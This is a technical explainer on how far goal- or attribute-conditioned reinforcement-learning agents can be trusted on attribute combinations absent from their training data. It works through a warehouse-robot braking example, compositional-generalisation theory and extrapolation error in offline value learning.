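# How far to trust a goal- or attribute-conditioned agent when asked for combinations absent from its training data

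## What an unseen combination is and what trusting the agent would require

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something, such as a robot, so as to collect as much reward as possible. The program learns a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action given the current state of the world. Usually, the program acts, observes the result, adjusts its policy and acts again. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this loop is often too expensive or dangerous in robotics, healthcare and self-driving cars. They describe an alternative, offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns its policy from a fixed set of recordings and acts in the real environment only after training has ended. The recordings may come from human operators, older programs or a mixture of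 the two, and whatever produced them is usually called the behaviour policy.

A conditioned policy takes a request as an additional input, such as a place to reach, a speed, a limit on cost, a target for total reward or a sentence in English. One trained policy can then serve many purposes. *AlignDiff* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) presents a planner whose users set attributes on a scale from 0 to 1 (speed, stride and "humanness" for a two-legged robot) and switch off the ones they do not care about. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a robot model whose prompt can hold the task in words, a duration, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a label for mistakes. In use, the developers always ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a duration near the fast end of the recordings for that task. The recordings of a given task may not include a single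 episode with all three properties, although fast episodes are often good ones too.

Training does not require anyone to have issued a request when the data was recorded. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) describes the common procedure, which takes a recorded moment, looks up what happened later in the same recording, and treats that outcome as if it had been the request. The policy then learns to predict the recorded action from the state and the outcome. If a robot happened to carry a light crate quickly, that run becomes an example of how to carry light crates quickly. The policy can therefore learn only from combinations that occurred in the recordings.

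### The warehouse robot

Suppose that a light crate and a heavy crate stand at the pick-up point of a warehouse. An order to the robot names a load (light or heavy) and a speed (slow or fast). Operators have driven the robot by remote control for some months, and the shares of their runs look like this:

| | Light | Heavy | Either load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Fast | 30% | 0% | 30% |
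| Either speed | 70% | 30% | 100% |

No operator ever drove fast with the heavy crate, and now a customer is in a hurry for exactly that crate.

The support of the data is the set of inputs that the process behind the data can produce with positive probability. The joint support, which covers speed and load together, has three members here: slow with light, slow with heavy, and fast with light. The marginal supports, which cover each attribute on its own, include every value, since the robot has gone slow and fast and has carried light and heavy loads. The order "fast, heavy" is an unseen combination because it lies inside both marginal supports but outside the joint one. Duan, He and colleagues (2025) call such cases "out-of-combination" in *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*.

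An order for a speed above any in the recordings poses a different problem, an unseen value. So does an order for a medium speed if the operators only ever drove at one lower and one higher speed. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, counting a problem as compositional only if training and test data cover the same values for every component. A gap in the middle of one component's range calls for interpolation, and a gap at the end calls for extrapolation. Duan and colleagues set a slightly looser condition. They pool the elements from all positions, so a bicycle seen only as the first vehicle in a scene also counts as familiar when it is the second. The stricter condition makes more sense for a request, since a speed cannot take the place of a load.

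These definitions can be hard to apply because whether a request is unseen depends on how finely one describes it. If "heavy" covers everything above 20 kilograms, a single fast run with a 21-kilogram crate makes "fast and heavy" a seen combination, even though it teaches the robot almost nothing about 60 kilograms. Duan and colleagues note that the choice of basic elements depends on the granularity the task needs. With large datasets, it can also be hard to tell what the data contains. Ai and colleagues had not deliberately collected data for some of their test tasks, yet they could not say definitively which tasks were unseen, because their recordings included so many related behaviours. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, found that D4RL, a standard set of benchmarks, contained supposedly unseen pairs of state and goal,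 so they had to build new datasets for their tests.

### Rare combinations, and gaps in time

A combination can also be absent by chance. If operators drove fast with the heavy crate in one run out of 1,000, a dataset of 1,000 runs would still have a 37% chance of containing no example. The combination is then rare but inside the support, so collecting more of the same data helps. With 10,000 runs, the chance of missing it falls below one in 10,000. More of the same data would not help the robot in the table, because even a million more runs by the same operators with the same habits would leave the cell at zero.

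Covering the missing combination would require changing how the data are produced, and there may be a reason nobody has done so. *AnyGoal* (2026), a study of learned models of the environment, points out that recordings of experts cover only the situation-action pairings the experts chose. Operators who slow down for heavy crates probably do so because a heavy load takes longer to stop. The missing combination of a heavy crate and high speed is therefore not a random sample of what the robot could do, and it may well be harder or more dangerous than the combinations around it.

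Stitching is easier to confuse with the problem of unseen combinations, partly because its literature uses similar words. Suppose that some recorded runs go from the loading dock to the charging station and others from the charging station to the far shelves, but none goes from the dock to the shelves. A policy that manages the whole trip has joined parts of different recordings in sequence. Ghugare and colleagues define the problem by pairs of state and goal that occur separately but never in one trajectory, and they call success at it combinatorial generalisation. They also prove that even unlimited data from the same behaviour policies need not supply the missing pairs. A fast run with the heavy crate is also missing from the data, but it differs from stitching because the recordings contain no moment of it. On the trip from dock to shelves, the robot is always doing something the recordings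 contain, and only the link between the two parts is missing.

Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, raised average success on navigation tasks that need stitching from 31% to 79% by training the policy on generated goals that lie further along other recorded trajectories. Their method recombines stretches already in the data, so this large gain is no evidence about an unseen combination such as driving fast with a heavy load. Some tasks involve both problems. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, distinguish "closed" tests, in which every solution can stay within recorded states, from "open" ones, in which an efficient solution is likely to leave them. In one open test, an agent trained only to move boxes between neighbouring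 quarters of a board has to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. If it drops one box early and leaves others halfway, it creates an arrangement absent from training, so it also faces an unseen combination.

### Why training does not fix the answer

The difference between rare and unseen shows up in a short piece of algebra. Write s for the state, a for an action, y for the request and β(a|s) for the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s. Training rewards the conditioned policy for giving high probability to the recorded action, given the state and the request. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best possible policy is simply the share of each action among the recorded cases with that state and that request. Bayes' rule turns this share into the form that Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised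 learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give for requests that name a total reward, and the algebra is the same for any request:

π(a|s,y) = β(a|s) · p(y|s,a) / p(y|s)

Here p(y|s) is how often the outcome y follows state s in the recordings, and p(y|s,a) is how often y follows s when the action was a. The policy starts from what the operators did and gives more weight to actions that tended to precede the requested outcome.

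If the state is the pick-up point and the request is "fast, light", p(y|s) is 0.3. If operators set off with a hard push on the accelerator in 40% of all runs, and 60% of those runs turned out fast and light, the policy should push hard with probability 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 0.8. For the request "fast, heavy", no run ended that way, so p(y|s,a) is zero for every recorded action and p(y|s) is also zero. The formula then gives 0.4 × 0/0, which is undefined. The same thing happens in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), where the request is just "succeed". Its formula multiplies the probability of each action by 1 + A/V, where V is the chance of success under the recorded behaviour and A is how much the action raises that chance. If the recorded behaviour never succeeds, V is zero and the formula is undefined.

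For a rare request, the denominator is small but the fraction is still defined. The guarantees that Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove require the denominator to be above zero, and they weaken as it shrinks.

A robot has to act even when the formula is undefined. If the policy were a plain table of counts, someone would have to fill the empty row by convention. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) gives the usual choice for ordinary imitation, which is to use observed frequencies where there are data and equal probability for every action where there are none. A neural network has no empty rows, because the weights fitted to the three familiar combinations also produce an output for the fourth. No term in the training objective depends on the quality of that output, so two networks can match the recordings equally well and disagree completely about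 the heavy crate. Their outputs for it depend on how their architecture and training procedure extend a pattern beyond the examples.

Networks that fit the same training data equally well can differ greatly on unseen combinations. Wiedemer and colleagues trained two networks to draw pictures of two simple shapes, using training pictures in which one shape could vary only while the other stayed in a fixed base form. Both networks fitted such pictures well, with R² scores of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When tested on all combinations, an ordinary network dropped to −0.50, which is worse than drawing the average picture every time. The other network, which drew each shape separately and then combined them by a built-in rule, stayed at 0.95. Language models can show a similar split. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues,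 2026) describes a model deliberately built to improve on questions with one label during training while its accuracy on the same questions with another label fell to zero.

The 0/0 does not prove that the robot will fail. A network's tendencies may happen to suit the problem, and large models often do fairly well. Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on seen tasks and lie between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. Even a routine order relies on those tendencies to some extent, because a robot with cameras never sees exactly the same state twice and so must generalise. But for a routine order, more data will bring recorded examples closer and closer to the case at hand, while for "fast, heavy" they never come closer than the neighbouring cells of the table.

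### What may lie behind a failure

If the robot does not deliver the heavy crate fast, there are at least three possible explanations, and they call for different repairs.

The request may be infeasible. If the motor cannot move that weight at that speed, for example, no behaviour would satisfy the request, and the agent should decline it. Current robot models do not reliably do so. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested two versions of the robot model GR00T on instructions for impossible actions. They held still in none of 400 episodes, and they completed some other task available in the scene in 61% and 73% of them.

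The request may also be feasible but not yet learned. The motor is strong enough and a skilled operator could do it, but the policy brakes as it would for a light crate and the load slides off. More or different data would help here. The recordings alone cannot distinguish this case from the infeasible one, because p(y|s) is zero in the dataset for both, although a different behaviour could make it positive only if the request is feasible. Telling them apart takes outside knowledge, such as the motor's specifications or the result of a careful trial.

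The third explanation is that the robot ignores part of the request. It carries the heavy crate at its usual slow pace, or sets off quickly with the light one. Either run looks smooth and competent because that combination was in the training data. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) reports a real case in which a robot was told to put a wine bottle on the stove. Its training data had examples of picking up the bottle and of placing things on the stove, but not of the two together. The robot picked up the bottle and put it on the rack, as in a task it had practised. Ai and colleagues plausibly suggest that this sort of error arises because, if the robot always did the same thing in a given scene, a model can fit the data without using the words. More recordings with the same pattern would not help. One can check for the problem by changing a single part of the instruction and seeing whether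 the behaviour changes with it.

### What trust could mean

Trusting the robot with this order can mean at least four things. One is that it will do what the order asked, with the right crate and at the right speed. Another is that it will do the job competently, so that the crate arrives upright and in the right place. A third is that it will not harm people, goods or itself on the way. A fourth is that it will signal when it cannot do the job, by stopping or asking before it sets off.

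Experiments on unseen combinations mostly measure obedience and competence. Dong and colleagues score their planner by the gap between the attributes a user requested and those the robot displayed. *ATOM-Bench* (2026) counts full and partial successes on real robot arms. In its tests, the model π0.5 scored 83.3% on single skills with one type of arm but completed only 15.8% of the tasks that combined them. These scores are useful, but they don't record how a failed run ended, so a crate that never left the pick-up point and a crate that went through a shelf both count as zero.

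Work on signalling is newer. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests whether robots decline when they should, and one of its prompts lists grounds for declining: a false premise, contradictory demands, a physically infeasible action, a capability the robot lacks, and an avoidable risk. The order for the heavy crate shows how hard such a list can be to apply. The crate is in plain view, the order is clear, and the robot has both driven fast and carried heavy loads. Only the grounds about feasibility and risk could apply, and the recordings don't show whether either does.

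Doing well by one meaning of trust can also make an agent do worse by another. A robot told to carry the heavy crate at full speed disobeys if it goes slowly, but in a busy aisle that may have been the safest choice, because at full speed it could hit someone. A benchmark that counts only completed orders gives a robot that stops and asks for help the same score as one that drops the crate.

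## When the data determine what to do at an unseen combination

To carry the heavy crate fast, the warehouse robot has to start braking early enough. Suppose that the recordings contain these braking distances, measured from the moment the brakes engage until the robot stands still:

| | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 m | 2 m |
| Fast | 4 m | ? |

One way to predict the distance for the heavy crate at high speed is to add the effects of speed and load. Going fast adds 3 m with the light crate, and the heavy crate adds 1 m at low speed. Adding both to the original 1 m gives 5 m. Another way is to multiply. Going fast makes the distance four times as long and the heavy crate makes it twice as long, so together they make it eight times as long, or 8 m. Both rules reproduce all three recorded distances exactly, so we cannot choose between them from the recordings alone.

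Physics does offer one. Brakes that apply a fixed force F stop a mass m moving at speed v by removing its kinetic energy, mv²/2, which takes a distance of mv²/(2F). Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the distance, and doubling the mass (robot and crate together) doubles it. The table shows the same ratios, so 8 m is right and assuming 5 m is dangerous. After 5 m of braking, the robot still has three eighths of its energy and will hit anything standing there at about 61% of its initial speed.

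The formula in the previous section gave 0/0 because it treats every combination as unrelated to the others. If a rule such as addition or multiplication links them, three cells of the table determine the fourth, but that value will be wrong if the rule is wrong.

Two attributes interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Speed and load interact when distance is measured in metres, because going fast adds 3 m with the light crate and 6 m with the heavy one. They do not interact on a logarithmic scale, because going fast multiplies the distance by the same factor with either crate, which adds the same amount to its logarithm. The assumption that attributes "do not interact" is therefore incomplete without a scale.

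### How few combinations an additive rule needs

Such rules are appealing because they require much less data. Six attributes with five values each make 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. An additive rule for all of them has only 25 adjustable numbers, one for a baseline combination and four for each attribute to cover the changes from its baseline value. Data on the baseline and the 24 combinations that differ from it in a single attribute are enough to determine the rule.

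Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, work out exactly which unseen combinations a given dataset determines. They write each combination as a string of zeros and ones, with a single 1 for each attribute's value. If the positions stand for slow, fast, light and heavy, "fast, heavy" is 0101. Under an additive rule, the data determine an unseen combination if its string is a weighted sum of the seen strings, with weights that add up to 1. They call the set of such combinations the discrete affine hull. Here 0101 equals 0110 (fast, light) plus 1001 (slow, heavy) minus 1010 (slow, light), position by position. Applying the same weights to the distances gives 4 + 2 − 1, as before.

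For two attributes, the condition can be checked by placing the seen combinations on a grid and linking any two that share a row or a column. Each linked group determines every cell where one of its rows crosses one of its columns, and the data determine no other cells. If the operators had only driven slowly with the light crate and fast with the heavy one, both speeds and both loads would occur in the data, but the two cells would not be linked. Nobody could then tell how much of the longer braking distance came from the speed and how much from the load.

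A large dataset can have the same defect. Suppose that, among the six attributes, values 1 and 2 of the first occur only with values 1 and 2 of the second, and values 3 to 5 of the first only with values 3 to 5 of the second. If the other four attributes vary freely, the data contain 8,125 combinations, more than half of the total. An additive rule cannot predict any of the other 7,500, because adding any amount to the effects of values 1 and 2 of the first attribute and subtracting it from those of the second changes the predictions for all the unseen combinations but none of the seen ones.

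If the combinations in the data are drawn at random, this kind of bad luck is unlikely. Mahajan and colleagues prove that, for m attributes with d values each, 2cd(m + 1 + ln d) random draws are enough to determine every combination with probability at least 1 − 1/c. With six attributes of five values, 861 draws give at least a 90% chance of determining all 15,625 combinations. Far fewer draws are probably enough, because the last step of the proof uses a loose inequality. But the warehouse operators did not choose combinations at random, and leaving out one block of combinations can do more harm than leaving out thousands that are scattered.

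### When the way of combining is known

Wiedemer and colleagues study a more general scheme that includes addition and multiplication as special cases. Each attribute goes through its own function, and a composition function then combines the results into one output. The separate functions may be complicated, and the training data must determine them, while the composition function must be known in advance.

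Their theorem guarantees correct outputs for all combinations if the model fits the training data perfectly and the data meet two main conditions. The first, compositional support, is that every value of every component occurs in the data. The second, sufficient support, is that the other components vary enough to make each component's contribution visible. In their test pictures, one shape can cover another. If the two shapes always sit close together, parts of the rear one never show, and no model could learn what they look like. Similarly, in the warehouse, if the heavy crate lengthened braking at low speed by less than the sensors can measure, slow runs with it would be in the data but would reveal almost nothing about the effect of its weight.

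Wiedemer and colleagues also tried breaking their conditions. When they kept the shapes so close together that parts of the rear one stayed hidden, the R² score over all combinations fell from about 0.95 to 0.59. When they left out a range of positions for one shape, the score fell only to 0.90, but the errors were concentrated in the missing range. When they made the shapes transparent, no training data could meet the sufficient-support condition, yet the model scored 0.98. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for success.

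The theorem allows strong interactions, as long as they all pass through the known composition function. For the robot, we would still need to know that function, because the same three recordings give 8 m if it is a product and 5 m if it is a sum. Wiedemer and colleagues argue that the composition function is approximately known in many cases, such as objects in a scene or instruments in a piece of music. They give language as a case where it is not known and a model would have to learn it.

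### Completing a table

A weaker assumption lets the data determine part of how two attributes interact. *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang, 2023) describes each attribute by a list of numbers learned from the data. Its prediction rule, called bilinear, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. With one number per list, this is the multiplicative rule. Longer lists allow more complicated interactions.

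This makes the problem one of matrix completion, which means filling in the blanks of a table under the assumption that its rank is low. The rank is the number of rows that one cannot build from the others. Suppose that the robot also rolls on for a moment before its brakes engage, and that there are now three speeds and three total masses, in the proportions 1, 2 and 3. The total stopping distances in metres might be:

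| | Mass 1 | Mass 2 | Mass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Speed 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Speed 3 | 12 | 21 | ? |

The distance travelled before braking is proportional to speed, and the braking distance is proportional to mass and to the square of speed. Two numbers for each speed and two for each mass are enough to describe the total, so the table has rank two. In the first two columns, the third row equals three times the second row minus three times the first (18 − 6 = 12 and 30 − 9 = 21). The same relation must hold in the third column, so the missing entry is 42 − 12 = 30 m, which is correct. Applied only to the corners of the table, the additive rule would give 14 m and the multiplicative rule 24 m.

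Simchowitz and colleagues divide such a table into four blocks, and the data have to cover three of them. The block diagonally opposite the missing one also has to contain every feature that matters in the missing one. In the simplest case, this means that it has the same rank as the whole table. Here that block is the four cells at the top left, and it has rank two. In the first braking table, the corresponding block was a single cell, which can only have rank one. Rank one is enough if the multiplicative rule holds, but if the true table may have rank two, any number in the missing cell is consistent with the data, including the 5 m of the additive rule.

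This method fails when a feature appears only in the missing block. If sliding begins only with heavy crates at high speed, the recorded rows and columns contain no trace of it. The method can also amplify small errors. With the weights of 3 and −3, a 10 cm error in one of the distances for mass 3 becomes a 30 cm error in the prediction.

Real tables rarely have exactly low rank, and usually have a few strong features and a long tail of weaker ones. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that prediction can still work if the tail shrinks gradually. For ordinary training, their guarantee requires the tail to shrink fairly fast and the learned features to be well behaved. They also give a two-stage training procedure that works when the tail shrinks more slowly.

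### Turning new values into new combinations

The same mathematics can sometimes help with a value that never occurred in the data. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta et al., 2023) describes a new input as a recorded one, the anchor, plus a difference. If the operators have driven at 1 and 2 metres per second and the requested speed is 3, the anchor can be 2 and the difference 1. Both occur in the data, 2 as a recorded speed and 1 as the gap between two recorded speeds. Only their pairing is new. During training, the model learns to predict each recorded case from another recorded case and the difference between them, using a bilinear rule. *Compositional Conservatism* (2024) applies this technique to offline reinforcement learning.

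Netanyahu and colleagues prove that it works under three assumptions. The training data have to cover three of the four blocks of anchors and differences. The true relationship has to be bilinear in the two. And the seen block has to exercise every feature, so that none is too faint to learn. The error on new inputs is then at most the training error multiplied by

κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴)

where κ measures how unevenly the data cover the blocks, M is the largest size of the true output and σ measures how strongly the weakest feature shows up in the data. The smallest possible κ is 3, because the training data have to cover three blocks at once. Even then, with M equal to σ, the multiplier is 585. So the theorem promises a small error on new inputs only if the training error is tiny.

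In practice, the method did better than one might expect from this bound, at least on suitable problems. In one task, a simulated robot had to push an object to goals on the opposite side of the table from those in its training data. Its average error was 0.02, against 0.012 for the expert and at least 0.159 for the other methods. The best of those others also used anchors and differences, but not the bilinear rule, so the rule itself seems to matter. In another task, a robot struck balls of a given mass towards a target. It had trained with masses of 60 to 130 and was tested with masses of 5 to 15. Its error was 0.149, against 0.105 for the expert and 0.274 for the next best method.

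On simple curves, the method extended periodic functions accurately but did much worse on polynomials. This isn't encouraging for braking distances, which grow with the square of the speed. The method also reached only about one width of the training range beyond the data, because further out the differences are also absent from the training data.

### Adding up energies instead of distances

The additive rule at the start of this section assumed that distances add up. Mahajan and colleagues make a weaker assumption about the probabilities of outcomes. Each attribute has an energy, a number that is low for outcomes that suit the attribute and high for those that do not. The probability of an outcome x is proportional to exp(−E₁(x, speed) − E₂(x, load)), so an outcome is likely only if it suits both attributes. Mahajan and colleagues show that this allows much richer interactions than adding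 outputs does, for example in pictures where shape, size and colour all affect the same pixels.

Because the energies add up, they cancel just as the distances did:

p(x | fast, heavy) ∝ p(x | fast, light) · p(x | slow, heavy) / p(x | slow, light)

A model of this form that matches the seen combinations perfectly therefore matches every combination in the discrete affine hull. This is not guaranteed outside the hull. Mahajan and colleagues construct a model that matches all the seen combinations perfectly but is wrong about an unseen one.

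The looser assumption still doesn't settle the robot's problem. Suppose braking distances vary a little from run to run and follow bell curves of equal width around 1, 2 and 4 m. The formula gives a bell curve around 5 m. If the variation is equal in percentage terms instead, so that the logarithms of the distances follow bell curves of equal width, the formula gives a distribution centred on 8 m. Both cases satisfy the assumption of additive energies, so the answer depends on small differences in how the distances vary, which might be hard to measure from a modest number of runs.

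Mahajan and colleagues tested their method on classifying images and texts, which is easier to score than controlling a robot. They removed one combination of attributes from the training data, such as one pairing of hair colour and gender in photographs of faces, and measured accuracy on the group that scored worst in the full test set. On the faces, an ordinary classifier scored 39.0% and theirs scored 81.8%, averaged over the choice of removed group. Theirs scored 89.0% when no group was removed. The ordinary classifier's average accuracy was 85.8%, so most of its failure on the worst group would not have been visible in an overall score. The gain was much smaller on a dataset with 360 groups, 23 of them missing from training, where accuracy on the worst group rose from 35.3% to 40.3%.

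The method needs a label for every attribute, and it fails if a pair of attributes has an effect that neither has alone. For example, an extra energy term that is nonzero only for fast runs with heavy crates would fit the recordings equally well, because they include no such runs. Some diffusion planners combine their conditions in a similar factorised form.

### A goal-reaching agent with built-in structure

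In *Compositional Transduction with Latent Analogies for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) build this sort of structure into an agent that learns to reach goals from recorded behaviour. In one example, a robot in a room with a drawer and a window has recordings of the drawer opening in several situations, but none with the window in its present state. The method divides what the robot observes into the parts that have to change to reach the goal (the drawer and the robot's own arm) and the context, which can stay as it is (the window). The division depends on the goal, so the drawer becomes context when the task is to close the window. An unseen combination is then a familiar change in a context where it was never recorded.

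The agent needs a description of the change that leaves the context out. Kim and colleagues start from the temporal distance d*(s,g), which is essentially the number of steps that the best possible behaviour takes to get from state s to goal g. This number alone is too little, because opening a drawer and closing a window may take equally long. They therefore compare the distances to the goal and to the starting state from every possible state x:

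α(s,g)(x) = d*(x,g) − d*(x,s)

Suppose that moving the drawer takes 10 steps, moving the window takes another 10, and the times add up. The task is to open the drawer while the window stays closed. From a state with the drawer closed and the window open, the goal is 20 steps away and the starting state is 10 steps away, a difference of 10. With both closed, the distances are 10 and 0, so the difference is again 10. From any state with the drawer open, it is −10. The window's steps are in both distances and cancel, so the same pattern of differences describes opening the drawer whether the window is open or closed. For closing the window, the differences depend on the window's position instead.

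The cancellation works like the one in 4 + 2 − 1, and it also depends on the times adding up. If an open window blocked the drawer, they would not, and the pattern would change with the context. Under assumptions that rule out such interference, Kim and colleagues prove that the pattern does not depend on context and contains enough information to choose the best actions.

Nobody can compute the differences from every possible state in a realistic environment, so the agent learns an approximation. One network turns the state x into a vector φ(x), another turns the goal g into a vector ψ(g), and training makes their inner product approximate the temporal distance. The difference at any state x then becomes φ(x) · (ψ(g) − ψ(s)), so the single vector ψ(g) − ψ(s) can represent the change. The agent's value estimate and its two policies all multiply features of the current state by features of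 this vector, as in the bilinear rules above. One policy proposes the change for the next few steps, and the other picks the movements to bring it about.

Kim and colleagues tested the agent on eight robot-arm datasets from OGBench, a benchmark for reaching goals from recorded data. It scored 56.3 on average, about 42% higher than the strongest competitor's 39.6. That competitor used the same vectors for changes and had about 25% more parameters, but it lacked the bilinear structure, so the gain probably comes from the structure rather than from model size.

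The gain is uneven, however. On a puzzle with a four-by-four grid of buttons, the new agent scored 84 and the best competitor 50. On the other seven datasets, it was at most 3 points ahead of the best competitor, and on the task with two cubes it was 10 points behind. The best competing scores on each dataset average about 53, but no single competitor did well on every dataset, so much of the new agent's advantage comes from its consistency.

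In a second, more direct test of unseen combinations, Kim and colleagues removed chosen pairs of task and context from the training data, three in the room with the drawer and five in the button puzzle. In the room, an agent could still succeed by a detour, such as locking the window, opening the drawer and unlocking the window again. The new agent solved the removed tasks directly in 73% of attempts in the room and 80% in the puzzle, against 51% and 66% for the best competitors. One competitor reached the goal in 87% of attempts in the room, but directly in only 45%. If only the final state matters, its detours are a good solution, and they stay within familiar combinations. The robot with the heavy crate has no such detour, because its order requires the unseen combination.

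The warehouse order also does not fit well into the split between context and change. The theory requires that the context not affect how the relevant parts respond to the robot's actions. A closed window usually meets this requirement when the task is to open a drawer, but a heavy crate does not when the task is to brake, because its weight changes how the robot slows down. The load would have to count as part of the task, so braking with it at high speed would be a new task rather than an old one in a new context.

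### Whether the recordings can confirm the structure

All these guarantees depend on an assumption about how attributes combine. It would help to check that assumption before relying on it, but a dataset with only enough combinations to determine the rule can't be used to test it. In the first braking table, the additive and multiplicative rules each have three adjustable numbers, so both fit the three recordings exactly. Likewise, the 25 combinations that determine an additive rule for six attributes will fit such a rule perfectly whether or not the attributes actually combine additively.

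With more recorded combinations, developers can check which rule fits. Suppose the operators had also driven at one and a half times the low speed, with braking distances of 2.25 m for the light crate and 4.5 m for the heavy one. From the other recordings, the additive rule predicts 2.25 + 2 − 1 = 3.25 m for the heavy crate at this speed, which is more than a metre too short. The multiplicative rule predicts the recorded 4.5 m. Developers can test a learned model in the same way by holding out a recorded combination, training on the rest and comparing the model's prediction with the recording.

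A rule that passes such tests can still fail at the unseen combination. The brakes might overheat only when stopping a heavy load from full speed, and then even 8 m would be too short. The tests cannot detect an effect that is zero in every recorded cell, however large it is in the missing one. The seen combinations can therefore refute a structure but cannot confirm that it holds beyond them.

Netanyahu and colleagues write that it is "not apparent which problems satisfy these assumptions" and leave classifying real cases to future work. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their central assumption may fail in realistic environments and that the learned vectors may still contain some information about the context.

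Until someone has evidence from outside the recordings, comparing the two rules at least shows which mistake would be worse. If the robot needs 8 m and is given 5 m, it will collide, while leaving an unnecessary 3 m wastes some floor space.

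## Value estimates outside the data and what conservatism protects

A person weighing a collision against some wasted floor space needs a rough idea of how bad each would be. Many agents use a learned value function instead. For a state s, an action a and a request g, the value Q(s,a,g) estimates the return, which is the total reward from taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Developers often set a reward of 1 for success, which ends the run, and 0 for every other step. They also multiply rewards by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. True values then lie between 0 and 1, and faster success is worth more.

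### How the update picks out overestimates

Q-learning, a standard way to learn such values, works through recorded steps. Each step consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. The request g is often something that the same run achieved later, as in the relabelling procedure for conditioned policies. The update looks up the current estimates for all possible next actions a′, selects the highest, and moves Q(s,a,g) towards the target

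r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′,a′,g)

The reward and the next state come from the recording, but the next action is whichever one currently has the highest estimated value, even if nobody ever took it.

Suppose the robot is approaching a shelf. In state s′, operators sometimes braked hard and sometimes gently, and the value estimates for these actions are 0.7 and 0.6. No operator swerved there. Swerving would tip the robot over, so its true value is 0, but the network outputs 0.9. With γ = 0.99, the target for the previous step becomes 0.89 instead of 0.69.

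This can happen even if the errors average zero. If ten actions are all worth 0.5 and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will average about 0.65. That estimate is used in the target for the preceding step, where taking the maximum again tends to select an overestimate. If every step adds 0.15 and the discount factor is 0.99, the estimates climb towards 0.15 × 0.99/0.01, or about 15, although no true value is above 1.

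An agent that can act in its environment will eventually try the swerve, tip over and lower its estimate of the swerve's value. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, point out that overestimates can even help such an agent by leading it to explore. An agent learning from a fixed dataset can't test its overestimates, so nothing corrects them.

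### The experiments that isolated the problem

Fujimoto and colleagues gave the name "extrapolation error" to unrealistic value estimates for state-action pairs outside the data. They studied it in several simulated tasks, including Hopper, in which a one-legged robot learns to hop. They trained DDPG, an algorithm in which one network estimates values and another learns to choose actions with high estimates. It learned from one of three datasets, without ever acting in the environment.

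The first dataset held all the experience of another DDPG agent over a million training steps, with strong random noise in its actions to make the data diverse. For the second, two agents trained at the same time on the same growing dataset, but only one of them acted. The third held a million steps by a fully trained expert.

In all three cases, the agent that never acted did much worse than the one that produced the data. The second case is the most informative, because the gap was large in every trial even though both agents used the same algorithm on identical data. The acting agent could test its own overestimates, while the other could learn only from the actions the first agent chose to test. With the expert's data, the learner soon drifted towards actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged. The estimates were unstable even with the first dataset, which was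 large and diverse.

Fujimoto and colleagues list two sources of error besides missing data. A few samples may misrepresent an environment with random outcomes, and training gives most weight to whatever is frequent in the data, which may differ from what the new policy does. For an unseen combination, missing data is the main concern. They prove that Q-learning, with its values stored in a table, finds the best behaviour for an altered environment in which every unrecorded action ends the run at once and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table. If the robot is already moving fast with the heavy crate, all its actions are unrecorded, so their values are all still the initial ones.

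The problem also arises when agents can act freely instead of learning from a fixed dataset. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) found it after enlarging the part of the value network's input that depends on the action. Jumps in the estimates coincided with large dips in reward. The researchers stabilised training by clipping the estimates in the targets to the range of values found in the data. For an unseen request, clipping would lower an estimate of 15 but leave a wrong estimate of 0.9 unchanged, because 0.9 is within that range.

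### Between the recorded actions and beyond them

Some unseen actions are riskier to evaluate than others. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) divides them by whether they lie inside the convex hull of the actions recorded in a given state, which is the set of all weighted averages of those actions with no negative weights. If operators always braked at 30% or 60% of full force, 45% is inside the hull and 100% is outside. Networks built from rectified linear units, a common component, tend to continue in straight lines beyond their data, so value estimates that are rising at the edge of the hull tend to keep rising outside it.

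The study trained value functions on four datasets from the D4RL benchmark. The training targets used only the next recorded action, with no search for the highest-valued one. After training, the study searched for the action with the highest estimated value in each state. These actions averaged 95% to 99% of the maximum possible size, compared with 62% to 84% for recorded actions, depending on the dataset. Layer normalisation, a common technique that keeps signals inside a network at a constant scale, barely changed this (94% to 99%). So even values learned without this search can mislead an agent that later picks the highest-valued action.

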